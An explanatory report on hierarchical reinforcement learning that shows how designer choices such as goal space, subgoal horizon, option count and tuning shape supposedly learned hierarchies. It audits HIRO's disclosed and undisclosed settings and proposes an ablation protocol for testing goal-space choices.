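# Reporting and testing design choices in hierarchical reinforcement learning papers

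## Hierarchical reinforcement learning and where the designer's instructions sit

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each time step $t$ the agent observes the state of its environment, $s_t$, and outputs an action, $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward $R_t$. The rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities over actions, is the policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, a sum of future rewards in which later rewards weigh less:

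$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a future reward counts than an immediate one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the policy in two. A high-level policy makes a decision every several steps, and a low-level policy outputs the primitive actions (joint torques, button presses) that carry it out. An agent with a single policy is called a flat agent.

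The case for the division is mostly that different decisions are needed at different timescales. A robot sends commands to its motors many times a second, but may need to make the important decision, such as which door to take, only once a minute. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, link the expected benefits to three old difficulties of reinforcement learning. An agent that commits to a coherent stretch of behaviour explores further than one that picks every action afresh. It has fewer decisions to consider when working out which ones led to a reward. And a skill it learned on one task may be useful on the next. They add that planning is easier over a few long steps than over many short ones, and that a person can follow "reach the stairs" more easily than a stream of joint forces. Current methods may not deliver all of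 these benefits. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, attributed most of the gain on their simulated robot tasks to exploration alone.

The overview also describes the drawbacks of hierarchy. Primitive actions alone can always represent an optimal policy, so a hierarchy doesn't expand what an agent can do in principle, and a fixed set of skills may limit it. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill, which spares the agent from learning the motor control until it meets a stuck door that needs a push and a jiggle. A decomposition that fits the task badly can slow learning or lock in a poor policy, and finding a decomposition can take more data and computation than solving the task with a flat agent. Because hierarchy helps when its structure matches the task, it is important to know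 who chose that structure.

### Two designs

One design uses options. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$: a set of states $I$ where the option may start, a sub-policy $\pi$ that selects actions while it runs, and a termination rule $\beta$ that gives the probability of stopping in each state. Their example is an option for opening a door. It may start wherever there is a door, its sub-policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it stops once the door is open. The high-level policy picks one option from a set of $K$, the option count, and in the simplest scheme waits until that option ends before picking again. The value of arriving in a new state $s'$ with option $o$ still running is then

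$$U(o, s') = (1 - \beta_o(s'))\,Q(s', o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

where $Q(s', o)$ is the expected return from carrying on with $o$, and $V(s')$ is the expected return from choosing afresh.

Under this definition, a person can write options by hand, as with the battery-docking controller that Sutton and colleagues describe, or an algorithm can learn them. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) train the sub-policies, the termination rules and the high-level policy together on the task reward, and write that "we only need to specify the number of desired options".

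In the other design, the goal-conditioned hierarchy, the high-level policy outputs a subgoal $g_t$, and one low-level policy takes both the state and the subgoal as input. The subgoal is a point in a goal space, the set of quantities in which subgoals are expressed. A goal map $\phi$ turns any state into a point in that space, so that the agent can compare where it is with where it should be. The map might keep the x,y position and drop the rest of the state, or it might be a neural network that outputs a learned vector. Each subgoal stays in force for $c$ steps, the subgoal horizon. Meanwhile the low-level policy earns an intrinsic reward, separate from the task reward, equal to the negative distance between the desired point and the achieved one:

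$$r_t = -\lVert g_t - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert$$

The high-level policy learns from the task reward, summed over the life of the subgoal. Its unit of experience is the transition

$$\left(s_t,\; g_t,\; \sum_{k=0}^{c-1} R_{t+k},\; s_{t+c}\right)$$

which has the same form as an ordinary step of reinforcement learning, stretched to $c$ steps. Details vary from paper to paper. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) squares the distance. *S3* (2026) expresses the subgoal as a displacement from the current state, as did HIRO, the method that Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. The skeleton has stayed the same.

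### A robot crossing two rooms

Suppose a wheeled robot has to carry a tray of glasses to a counter in the next room. Its state is its x,y position in metres, its heading and the tilt of the tray. Each primitive action is a wheel command that moves it up to half a metre. The robot starts at (2, 2), the only doorway is at (6, 2) and the counter is at (10, 5). The task reward is −1 for every step until the robot arrives. The designer sets $\phi(s) = (x, y)$ and $c = 10$.

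At step 0, the high-level policy reads the state and outputs the subgoal (6, 2), the doorway. The low-level policy reads the state and the subgoal and outputs a wheel command, which moves the robot to (2.5, 2). The doorway is now 3.5 metres away, so the intrinsic reward is −3.5. The next two commands earn −3 and −2.5. After the eighth command, the robot is in the doorway and the intrinsic reward is 0. The high-level policy doesn't output another subgoal until step 10, so the robot waits there for two more steps.

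Those ten steps give the low-level policy ten intrinsic rewards to train on, which add up to −14. The high-level policy gets one transition, containing the starting state, the subgoal (6, 2), a summed task reward of −10 and the state at step 10. The high-level policy then outputs the subgoal (10, 5), five metres away, and the robot reaches the counter at step 20.

This robot's high-level policy had to learn to go through the doorway, because no one told it to. A paper could fairly report that the agent discovers its own subgoals, but a person made several decisions that shaped the trip.

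Tilt is part of the state, but $\phi$ drops it from the goal space, so no subgoal can specify a level tray, and the intrinsic reward is the same whether the glasses are upright or on the floor. A penalty for spills in the task reward would reach only the high-level policy, which could respond only by choosing different positions as subgoals. If the designer had kept tilt in $\phi$, the same algorithm would have rewarded different driving. Such restrictions are common and are sometimes stated openly. In their 2019 experiments, Nachum and colleagues fixed all subgoals to relative x,y coordinates. They explained that these coordinates suit navigation tasks and gave experimental control as the reason for fixing them. A similar restriction in research on learning skills without a task reward, the x-y prior, limits the skill-learning objective to the agent's x,y coordinates.

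The horizon causes the two idle steps in the doorway. A well-trained high-level policy could recover some of the loss by choosing a point beyond the doorway, but it could not choose a new point before step 10, even if somebody shut the door at step 3. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) built a small grid world where an agent that must finish each subtask needs 12 steps on average, while an agent that learns and acts with a new choice at every step needs 8.

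With options, the designer need not fix $c$. If one option drives to the doorway and its termination rule ends it there, control returns to the high-level policy at step 8 and the robot saves two steps. But the designer still has to fix $K$, which caps the number of distinct behaviours available. With $K = 1$, the high-level policy has nothing to decide. Bacon and colleagues gave their agent two options in Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, and that choice helped to produce a split in which one option specialised in sequences with the up button and the other in sequences with the down button.

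Tuning covers everything a person adjusts until training works, such as learning rates, exploration noise, the discount factor and penalty weights. Some of these settings also instruct the agent how to behave. Bacon and colleagues found that their learned options tended to get shorter over time. Training on return gives no reason to keep options long, since primitive actions suffice for any task. For the Atari games, they made behaviours last longer by adding a constant, $\xi = 0.01$, to the estimated advantage of staying with the current option over choosing afresh. An option then continues even when it is slightly worse than the best alternative.

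### Relocated specification

In earlier hierarchical methods, designers wrote such instructions out explicitly, so readers could see what the agent had to be told. In MAXQ, a 1998 framework that Klissarov and colleagues describe, the designer specifies the whole tree of subtasks and the agent learns within it. In hierarchies of abstract machines, from 1997, the designer supplies a partial program and marks the points where the agent must choose.

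A method that learns its subgoals has no such document, but the designer still supplies part of its content through other choices. For example, a designer who sets the goal space with $\phi(s) = (x, y)$ defines progress as movement across the floor. This is a large hint, because progress does mean that in many benchmark tasks. In this report, relocated specification means designer guidance that has moved from explicit subgoals or rewards into choices such as the goal space, the horizon, the option count or the tuning.

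A choice counts as relocated specification if changing it changes which behaviours the agent can express or which behaviours earn it reward. Choices that affect neither, such as the brand of graphics card or the logging interval, are ordinary engineering.

The first half of the test has a precise counterpart. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, treat a subgoal as a label for whatever low-level behaviour it sets off, and write $\Psi$ for the mapping from a state and a subgoal to that behaviour. The goal map shapes $\Psi$, and $\Psi$ limits what the high-level policy can bring about. They measure the damage as the largest gap in value, over all states, between the best policy free to call any $c$-step behaviour and the best policy confined to $\Psi$:

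$$\text{SubOpt}(\Psi) = \sup_{s}\; V^{\pi^*}(s) - V^{\pi^*_{\text{hier}}}(s)$$

They also bound the gap for $c = 1$ and deterministic low-level policies. If, for every state and action, some subgoal leads to the same distribution over next states as the action to within $\epsilon$ in total variation (a distance between distributions that runs from 0 to 1), the gap is at most $\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} R_{max}\,\epsilon$, where $R_{max}$ is the largest absolute reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the multiplier on $R_{max}\,\epsilon$ is 19,800. The values of two policies can differ by at most $200\,R_{max}$ at that discount, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below about 0.01.

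The robot with the tray is far from that. A smooth wheel command and a jerky one may end at the same spot with the tray at different angles. Both correspond to the same x,y subgoal, so no choice of subgoal can recover both, and $\epsilon$ is as large as it can be. Whether this lowers performance depends on the task reward. If spills carry no penalty, the x,y map loses nothing that affects the reward. So the test identifies choices that can matter, and an experiment is needed to find out whether they do.

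Tuning is harder to classify. A discount factor or a constant such as $\xi$ enters the objective, so it passes the test directly. So does reward clipping, which limits all rewards to a range such as −1 to 1. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if every non-zero reward is larger than one, clipping changes the aim from collecting the largest total to collecting rewards as often as possible. A learning rate does not change the objective, but a person who tries fifty learning rates and keeps the run that solved the maze has still passed knowledge about the maze to the agent through the selection. For such settings, it is more important to report the search than the value it produced.

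A good objection to all this is that every learner needs some built-in bias, because without any it has no basis for preferring one generalisation over another. Klissarov and colleagues invoke the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that no learning method beats all others across every possible problem, and conclude that the benefit of hierarchy depends on its fit with the task. They also note that specifying a start set, a sub-policy and a termination rule for every option is a combinatorial problem, which practical methods make tractable by restricting the search. Many let every option start anywhere, and some force options to end after a set number of steps. On this view, choosing the goal space by hand is a normal part of research. Hessel and colleagues grant that stronger biases can bring faster and better learning.

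The objection is right that such choices exist, and it defeats any demand for a hierarchy free of human guidance. It doesn't weaken the case for disclosing and testing that guidance, because the complaint is about choices that a paper leaves out or never varies. Hessel and colleagues write that the cost of a bias "is often hidden", since a team may take over settings from earlier work on the same benchmark without knowing how much effort went into finding them or how specific they are to it. They also tested such choices by replacing several hand-made components of an Atari-playing agent with adaptive ones, and performance stayed competitive across 57 games. They then moved both versions, with no further tuning, to 28 continuous control tasks, and the adaptive version did better on many of them.

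### The vocabulary of testing

An ablation removes or replaces one component and holds the rest fixed. Replacing the robot's x,y goal map with one that keeps the whole state, while leaving the horizon, networks and training time unchanged, would show whether the agent depended on the designer's choice of goal space. A sensitivity sweep varies one setting over a range and reports every result. Training the same robot with horizons of $c = 1, 5, 10, 20$ and $50$, and including the values at which it never leaves the first room, would show how narrow the range of workable horizons is. If a paper reports only the best value, the sweep is part of the tuning and doesn't show this range.

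The search budget is the number of configurations and training runs spent choosing a method's settings. It matters because tuning can determine which method performs best. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, compared ten algorithms that learn from fixed datasets. On the 49 datasets where they could compare their tuned models with the original implementations at published settings, IQL overtook BCQ after tuning. They did not choose the algorithms to study hierarchy, but hierarchical agents usually have more to tune because they have two policies, two sets of learning rates, and a horizon or an option count.

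This affects the comparison with the flat baseline, an agent with a single policy and no hierarchy. If the robot's designers used 200 training runs to tune the hierarchical agent but ran the flat one with its default settings, a performance gap could come from the hierarchy, the x,y hint in the goal map or the extra tuning. Giving the flat agent 200 tuning runs too would address the difference in tuning. Separating the effects of the hierarchy and the hint also requires an ablation of the goal map.

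## Listing the design choices behind a "learned" hierarchy

An ablation or sensitivity sweep can only test a choice that somebody has noticed. The choices behind a hierarchy may be scattered across a paper's main text, appendix and code, or an earlier paper, so an author, reviewer or auditor first needs to collect them in one record.

### The procedure

The place to start is the boundary between the two levels. The high-level and low-level policies affect each other through only a few quantities, and a person usually fixed the format, range or timing of each one. Five steps produce the record:

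1. Write out one cycle of training, from one high-level decision to the next, and mark every quantity that passes between the levels. The subgoal or the option's number goes down. The state at the end of the cycle and the summed task reward go up, as does the signal that an option has ended. The intrinsic reward counts too, because it depends on the subgoal.
2. Under each quantity, list the fixed numbers and functions behind it. For a subgoal, these are the goal map $\phi$, the limits on each dimension and the horizon $c$.
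3. List what each policy observes, since a policy cannot respond to something missing from its input.
4. For every item, record who set it, from what knowledge, with what alternatives, and where a reader can find it.
5. Compare the record with the code that produced the results, and note any disagreement.

The person who set an item may be one of the authors, a designer of the environment or whoever wrote the code the authors built on. If an algorithm learned the item, the entry lists the training objective and who chose it.

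The entry on knowledge shows how much help the agent received. A designer who copies joint limits from a robot's description file uses knowledge of the robot and would copy the same limits for any task. Picking x,y coordinates because the benchmark is a maze gives the agent much more help, because it uses knowledge of the task.

The alternatives should include the values that the authors tried and the obvious ones that they didn't. "Not reported" is a valid entry and isn't meant as a criticism. If a method lacks an item altogether, as a goal-conditioned hierarchy lacks an option count, the entry should be "none", because readers can't tell whether a blank is deliberate or an oversight.

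Several items need more than one value. The goal map needs limits for every dimension of the goal space, since the high-level policy can't choose subgoals outside them. The distance function needs its weights, including any that come only from the choice of units. Some methods reward the low-level policy only when it gets within a set distance of the subgoal, and that threshold needs an entry separate from the one for task success. Exploration noise needs a value for each level.

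A fixed horizon has known alternatives. In *Sub-Policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the sub-policies run for random lengths of time. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021), the high-level policy also chooses when the low-level policy should reach the subgoal. For a method with options, the list should include the option count $K$ and any penalty on termination, such as the constant $\xi$ that Bacon and colleagues used to keep options running.

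The scale of the intrinsic reward matters more when the designer adds the task reward to it, because the scale then sets the trade-off between the two. If the low-level policy trains on intrinsic reward alone, multiplying that reward by ten leaves the best behaviour unchanged, though it may affect training.

Pre-training tasks can contain a lot of guidance. As a comparison, Nachum and colleagues ran SNN4HRL, an earlier method that trains a set of skills before the agent meets the task. They set the number of skills to six and added a bonus tied to a grid of x,y positions, an x-y prior that led the agent to learn skills for walking in different directions. In *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration*, Gehring, Synnaeve and colleagues argue that much work on skill discovery depends on a prior of this kind, stated or not. They also show how to disclose one. They pre-train a low-level policy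 to reach target values for features such as torso orientation and foot position, and write that their selection and normalisation of features "represents the prior knowledge that we utilize for unsupervised pre-training".

### How HIRO works

HIRO (2018) is a useful case because the paper discloses a great deal but leaves some gaps. Recent work has other concerns, such as scale. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) reports about 35 times the throughput of existing hierarchical methods.

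The agent is a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, which applies torques to eight joints. In Ant Maze, it walks to the end of a ⊃-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, it has to go around a block and push it aside. In Ant Fall, it pushes a block into a chasm and crosses on top of it. In Ant Gather, it collects apples and avoids bombs.

Nachum and colleagues wanted to avoid the task-specific design that earlier methods required. Every environment already supplies observations, so they used observations as subgoals and called the setup "fully general".

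Each subgoal $g_t$ is a desired change in the observation, so between high-level decisions a fixed formula updates it at every step to keep the target in the same place while the ant moves:

$$h(s_t, g_t, s_{t+1}) = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$$

If the high-level policy sets a subgoal of 5 units in the x direction and the ant moves 1, the updated subgoal is 4. The intrinsic reward is the negative of this remaining distance.

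The high-level policy trains on stored transitions, and these go out of date. Early in training, a request for 5 units forward may produce a stumble of 1 unit. Once the ant can walk, the same request has a different result, and the old transition misleads the high-level policy. HIRO's off-policy correction replaces the stored subgoal with one that better explains, for the current low-level policy $\mu^{lo}$, the actions that the ant took at the time. It picks the candidate $\tilde{g}$ with the highest score:

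$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \lVert a_i - \mu^{lo}(s_i, \tilde{g}_i) \rVert^2$$

There are ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random draws centred on that change. The draws have a spread of half the limit on each dimension, or 5 units for x and y. Nachum and colleagues state that they biased the candidates towards suitable values "given our knowledge of the problem".

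### The choices inside HIRO

The observation includes positions and velocities, but Nachum and colleagues kept only the positions (the torso's x, y and z coordinates, its orientation and the joint angles) in the goal space. They state this in the main text and explain that they preferred it to the torso's position alone because it is more generic. A follow-up paper by the same four authors describes HIRO's goal space differently, as a "pre-determined" subset of the observation and, in an appendix, as "a type of oracle", meaning a source of information that an agent wouldn't normally have. Both descriptions are defensible, because the algorithm accepts any goal space but a person had to choose one before the experiments could run.

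The HIRO paper's appendix limits the subgoals to ±10 for x and y, ±0.5 for z, ±1 for the torso's orientation, and the ranges in the robot's description file for the joints. Nachum and colleagues don't explain the ±10, which is a little more than the 8-unit width of a corridor. Someone using a much larger maze or a smaller robot would probably need a different limit.

These limits have a further effect, because the intrinsic reward adds up all the dimensions without weights. Suppose the high-level policy asks for the maximum change in every dimension and the ant hasn't moved yet. For the joints, take limits of 0.5 and 0.3, the values in *hiro pytorch*, an independent re-implementation from the University of Colorado Boulder that represents orientation with four numbers. The distance to the subgoal is then

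$$\sqrt{200 + 0.25 + 4 + 1.36} \approx 14.3$$

where the terms stand for x and y together, height, orientation and the eight joints. The x,y part makes up 97% of the sum. Moving one unit closer in x raises the reward by 0.68, while putting all eight joints into exactly the requested pose raises it by 0.05. The other terms weigh more once the ant is close to the target position, but for most of a long walk the ant is earning its reward by moving across the floor. The formula treats every dimension alike, and the units bring the x,y preference back in. Gehring and colleagues describe this general pattern, in which position features implicitly impose a prior by contributing most of the reward. The follow-up's authors also found that HIRO's goal space performed about as well as x,y alone when the observations contained no images.

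The HIRO paper does not state the value of $c$. The nearest number it gives is the 10-step interval between training updates of the high-level policy. The omission makes the limits harder to interpret. The path along the middle of the corridor in Ant Maze is about 48 units long and an episode lasts 500 steps, so an ant that takes the whole episode to walk it covers about 1 unit every 10 steps. At that speed, the ant could reach a subgoal 10 units away if $c = 100$, but if $c = 10$ the subgoal works only as a direction to walk in.

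Exploration noise is another case where one number has several effects. Nachum and colleagues list a standard deviation of 1.0 for both levels. If this is in subgoal units, as it is in *hiro pytorch*, the noise is a tenth of the limit for x and y but two to three times the limit for the joints. During exploration, the requested position would then stay close to what the high-level policy chose, while the requested pose would be close to random.

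The HIRO paper does not mention that HIRO set the x,y coordinates to zero in the low-level policy's input. Nachum and colleagues report this in the follow-up's appendix, where they list how their new training setup differs from HIRO. The low-level policy still received the distance left to cover, but it had no information about where in the maze the ant was. Presumably this helped a gait learned in one corridor to work in the next. It also prevented the low-level policy from learning to behave differently at a particular spot, so this choice meets the test for relocated specification.

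### What the ablations covered

Nachum and colleagues compared HIRO with four variants, using ten random seeds for each.

In one variant of HIRO, the low-level policy also trained on old experience relabelled with random subgoals. This variant learned faster at first but then levelled off. In another, the low-level policy trained on random subgoals for two million steps and then stayed frozen while the high-level policy trained. This second variant did worse than HIRO on the harder navigation tasks, where the ant needs different movements at different stages, but better on Ant Gather.

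HIRO's agent still did fairly well overall without the off-policy correction, though the correction clearly helped on Ant Push and Ant Fall. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) later found that relabelling of this kind also sped up learning on a U-shaped Ant Maze. That paper's new relabelling method depends on a hand-set shift size, and its final performance is sensitive to the value, so the shift size is another design choice to report.

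The last variant, a flat agent, made almost no progress. It lacked both the hierarchy and the goal space that came with it, so their effects can't be separated from this result.

The other three variants change how the agent trains but keep the same subgoal contents and limits, horizon, reward scales, noise and zeroed coordinates.

Nachum and colleagues come closest to testing the goal space in a separate comparison of HIRO with FeUdal Networks, an earlier method that learns its goal space along with its policies. The official FeUdal Networks code wasn't available, so they rebuilt its main ideas inside HIRO one at a time. When they replaced the positional goal space with a learned embedding, the success rate fell from 0.99 to 0 on Ant Maze, from 0.92 to 0 on Ant Push and from 0.66 to 0 on Ant Fall, and the score on Ant Gather fell from 3.02 to 0.03. They suggest that subgoals made from observations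 give the low-level policy a strong training signal from the start.

This is good evidence that the goal space mattered a lot, stronger than anything in the section on ablations. But it tests only one alternative, a network trained end to end, and doesn't show which of the positional dimensions the ant needed or how much the limits contributed. Another variant in the same comparison tests the distance function by rewarding the ant for moving in the requested direction, whatever the distance. It succeeded on 16% of Ant Maze trials.

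### The record for HIRO

In the last column, "text" and "appendix" refer to the HIRO paper and "follow-up" to the later paper by the same authors.

| Choice | Value | Who set it, from what knowledge | Alternatives tested | Where disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal map $\phi$ | Torso position and orientation, joint angles; no velocities | Authors; knowledge of the robot, with generality as the stated aim | Learned embedding | Text |
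| Subgoal limits | ±10 for x,y; ±0.5 for z; ±1 for orientation; joint ranges | Authors; joint ranges from the robot's file, no source given for ±10 | None reported | Appendix |
| Distance function | Euclidean, unweighted | Authors; generality | Direction only | Text |
| Subgoal success threshold | None; the reward is the distance itself | Authors | None reported | Text |
| Task success threshold | Within 5 units of the target on the last step | Authors; no reason given | None reported | Appendix |
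| Horizon $c$ | Fixed, value not stated | Not stated | None reported | Symbol in text |
| Option count, termination penalty | None; subgoals are continuous and expire after $c$ steps | Follows from the design | Not applicable | Text |
| Reward scale | 1.0 for the low level, 0.1 for the high level | Authors; no reason given | None reported | Appendix |
| Exploration noise | Standard deviation 1.0 at both levels | Authors; no reason given | None reported | Appendix |
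| Relabelling candidates | Ten, most of them near the change that occurred | Authors; "our knowledge of the problem" | No correction, and several other corrections | Text and appendix |
| Pre-training | None | Authors | Two million steps on random subgoals | Text |
| Low-level policy's input | x,y set to zero | Authors; no reason given | None reported | Follow-up |
| Observation | Positions, velocities, time step, target location | Authors, on top of earlier environment code | None reported | Appendix and code |
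| Joint strength | ±30, reduced from ±150 | Authors, changing the ant from the rllab benchmark | None reported | Appendix |
| Learning algorithm | TD3, with slightly smaller networks | Inherited from its 2018 paper | None reported | Text and appendix |

Most of these entries come from the HIRO paper, including several that weaken its claim to generality. Nachum and colleagues also described corrections that they tried and rejected, and released their code. The alternatives column is the weakest, because they searched the settings of the competing methods and described part of that search, but reported no search for HIRO's own settings.

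### How the list goes wrong

Readers may find some values, such as the horizon, only in code. In *hiro pytorch*, the horizon and the interval between high-level training updates are separate settings that both default to 10. The HIRO paper gives only the interval, so its readers would have to guess that the horizon is the same. The program also defines its goal space as the first 15 numbers of the observation, so adding a sensor reading at the front of the observation changes the goal space without any edit to the algorithm.

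The observation vector can contain hidden design choices even when authors say they use it unaltered, because whoever writes the environment chooses part of the goal space. The TensorFlow authors' file that defines the ant has a switch, on by default, that includes the x,y coordinates. With the switch off, subgoals built from the remaining positions could describe a pose but not a place to go. The file also leaves everything except the ant's own body out of the observation, so in Ant Push no subgoal can specify where the block should end up.

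Design choices also get lost when a paper builds on earlier ones. The low-level policy in *hiro pytorch* receives the full observation, including x,y, although a comment in the code refers readers to the original paper for its parameters. One would expect this from a programmer who followed the paper and had not seen the follow-up's appendix. The programmer took the environments almost entirely from the TensorFlow release, which drew on rllab. The entry "we follow HIRO" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version.

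The opposite mistake is to treat a re-implementation as a record of the original work. One test in *hiro pytorch* lists 16 limits for a subgoal that has 15 dimensions in another test. Values taken from a re-implementation therefore need a label that identifies their source.

Authors can prevent some of these problems by having the program save its settings whenever it trains. *hiro pytorch* saves its command-line options, which cover the horizon, the subgoal size and the reward scale. The saved file omits the subgoal limits, the exploration noise and the switch for the x,y coordinates, because the programmer wrote those values elsewhere in the code.

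## Testing the choice of goal space

The record for HIRO lists one tested alternative to the goal map, a learned embedding, and no tested alternatives to the limits on the subgoals. That is too little to show what the designers' choice contributed. A goal space can leave out something the task requires or include things that make no difference, and a good test can detect both mistakes.

Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that makes the mistake of leaving something out precise. They call an encoding of targets control-sufficient if it never merges two targets that require different actions from the same state:

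$$\phi(s, g) = \phi(s, g') \;\Rightarrow\; \Pi^*(s, g) = \Pi^*(s, g')$$

Here $\Pi^*(s, g)$ is the set of best actions in state $s$ for reaching target $g$, and the encoder takes both the current state and the target as input. The x,y goal space for the robot with the tray fails this condition because it maps "at the counter with the tray level" and "at the counter with the tray tipped" to the same subgoal, although reaching them requires different driving.

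Keeping too many distinctions in the goal space loses nothing in principle, but it makes learning harder because the high-level policy has more subgoals to choose between and less experience with each.

### The protocol

The protocol trains the agent with its chosen goal space and then with four replacements, using the same algorithm, networks, horizon and training time.

| Replacement goal space | If the agent does clearly worse | If the agent does about as well |
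|---|---|---|
| The full observation | The designer's selection was helping, and the paper should credit it | The method doesn't need the selection on this task |
| A space learned from experience | The method relies on knowledge that its training doesn't recover | The agent can find its own subgoals, apart from any settings copied from the chosen space |
| The chosen space plus irrelevant dimensions | Part of the designer's help was knowing what to leave out | The method tolerates some surplus |
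| The chosen space minus a relevant dimension | The task needs that dimension, and the experiment can detect a bad goal space | The task doesn't need it, or another part of the agent makes up for the loss |

The last row is also a check on the experiment itself. Suppose the designer of the tray robot drops y and keeps only x. The high-level policy sets the goal x = 10, the robot drives straight from the doorway at (6, 2) to (10, 2), and it receives the best possible intrinsic reward while standing three metres from the counter. If the success rate stays high after this change, then probably either the task ends too easily or the low-level policy also receives the task reward. Either would make the other three results hard to interpret.

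Holding everything else fixed is difficult because each new goal dimension has its own limits and weight. HIRO's units favoured x and y so heavily that a "full observation" variant in raw units could in effect be an x,y variant. If the observation includes fast-changing joint velocities, they could instead outweigh position. To address this, authors can divide each dimension by its typical spread and report results with and without the rescaling. Success thresholds need the same care, because coming within 0.1 of a target is much harder in thirty dimensions than in three.

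The measure of success should not favour the goal space under test. An agent with x,y subgoals will look good if the score counts the x,y positions it visits. A score based on the task reward avoids this if some of the tasks require more than moving to a location.

It also helps to give the same goal spaces to a one-level agent that receives its goals from the environment. If a change harms both agents, the goals have become harder to reach. If it harms only the two-level agent, the problem probably comes from having a policy choose the subgoals.

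### One dimension too many

In *Hierarchical Policy Learning Is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019) made that comparison with a simulated Fetch robot arm. In the reach task, the arm moves its gripper to a random location. In the pick-and-place task, it picks up an object and moves it to a random location.

Their one-level agent used hindsight experience replay, which stores another copy of each attempt with the place the agent actually reached as the goal, so that failures also provide examples of success. Their two-level agent, Hierarchical Actor-Critic, used the same technique and added a high-level policy that sets subgoals.

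The original goal space was the x, y and z coordinates, which earlier work had shown to be effective. Dwiel and colleagues then introduced three flaws that a learned goal space might have:

- They rotated two of the axes by 45 degrees, so that each new coordinate mixed two of the old ones.
- They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate. A goal counted as reached within a distance of 0.1.
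- They added a fourth coordinate that was always zero. An autoencoder, a network that compresses observations into a few numbers and reconstructs them, can produce such a coordinate if it has more numbers available than it needs.

They tested every combination of these changes, with 100 trials per combination and agent on reach and 20 on pick-and-place.

Rotation made no difference to either agent, so a learned goal space may not need axes that match natural quantities such as height, at least on tasks like these. The noise slowed the one-level agent and had a negligible effect on the two-level agent. The abstract says that noise had no effect, which is accurate only for the two-level agent. Increasing the noise about fourfold made the reach task unachievable.

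The two-level agent converged after about 10 epochs of training without the constant zero, but had not converged after 100 epochs with it. The one-level agent learned equally well in both cases.

The cause may be how each agent gets its goals. The one-level agent never receives an impossible goal, because the environment always sets the fourth coordinate to zero. In the two-level agent, the high-level policy has to output the fourth coordinate itself, and nothing the arm does can change the achieved value from zero. Dwiel and colleagues concluded that the high-level policy had trouble learning that only a small part of its output range was valid.

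They tested this further by removing the extra coordinate from the goals the high-level policy received, while leaving it in the subgoals the policy had to produce. None of ten trials converged. They then added two remedies from Hierarchical Actor-Critic. One penalizes the high-level policy for setting subgoals that the low-level policy fails to reach. The other rewrites stored high-level decisions as if the subgoal had been the point the arm reached. The remedies weren't enough, which is surprising because every rewritten decision has the correct zero in the fourth coordinate.

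This explanation may be incomplete. The high-level policy's outputs ranged from −0.1 to 0.1 in each coordinate. If that range also applied to the added fourth coordinate, that coordinate could not by itself put a subgoal beyond the 0.1 threshold. It would only reduce the tolerance left for the gripper's position. A value of 0.08, for example, would require the gripper to come within 0.06 of the requested position instead of 0.1. Subgoals would be harder to reach but not impossible, so something else in the training may have contributed to the collapse.

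This is strong evidence that one useless dimension can ruin a hierarchical agent, but it comes from one algorithm on two short tasks. A method that rewards the low-level policy by distance, as HIRO does, might respond differently. Suppose the requested position is one unit away and the subgoal also asks for a change of 5 in a dimension that can't change. Reaching the position shortens the total distance from $\sqrt{26}$ to 5, so the reward still rises, but by only 0.10 instead of 1.

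A constant is also the simplest kind of irrelevant dimension. Real observations contain many dimensions that change for reasons unrelated to the task, such as the reading of a noisy sensor, so authors who run this test should add a second variant that includes one.

### Learned spaces against x,y coordinates

In their paper on near-optimal representations, Nachum and colleagues ran the protocol's comparisons with the full observation and with learned spaces. They used an ant in Ant Maze, Ant Push, Ant Fall and two new tasks where it has to push a small block to a target. They also used a point mass in a simpler maze.

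Their reference was an agent with the ant's x,y position as its goal space, which they called an oracle. They compared it with the whole observation and with four kinds of learned space:

- a variational autoencoder, trained to reconstruct the observation;
- Embed to Control, an earlier method that learns a space in which the effects of actions are roughly linear;
- end-to-end learning, in which the task reward alone shapes the space;
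- their own method.

Each agent trained for 10 million steps, and the paper reports the median of ten trials. Several methods worked in the point-mass maze. With the ant, only the paper's own method came close to the x,y oracle, and most of the others made no progress.

Using the whole observation as the goal space failed, which under the protocol shows that selecting the right quantities was a real contribution. A person doesn't always have to make that selection, though, since the paper's method succeeded without one doing so.

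Their method trains the goal map $\phi$ together with a second network, $p$, which reads the current state and the next $c$ actions and predicts where in the goal space the agent will go. For each of those $c$ steps, the loss is

$$D(\phi(s_{t+k}),\, p) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{s}}\left[\exp(-D(\phi(\tilde{s}),\, p))\right]$$

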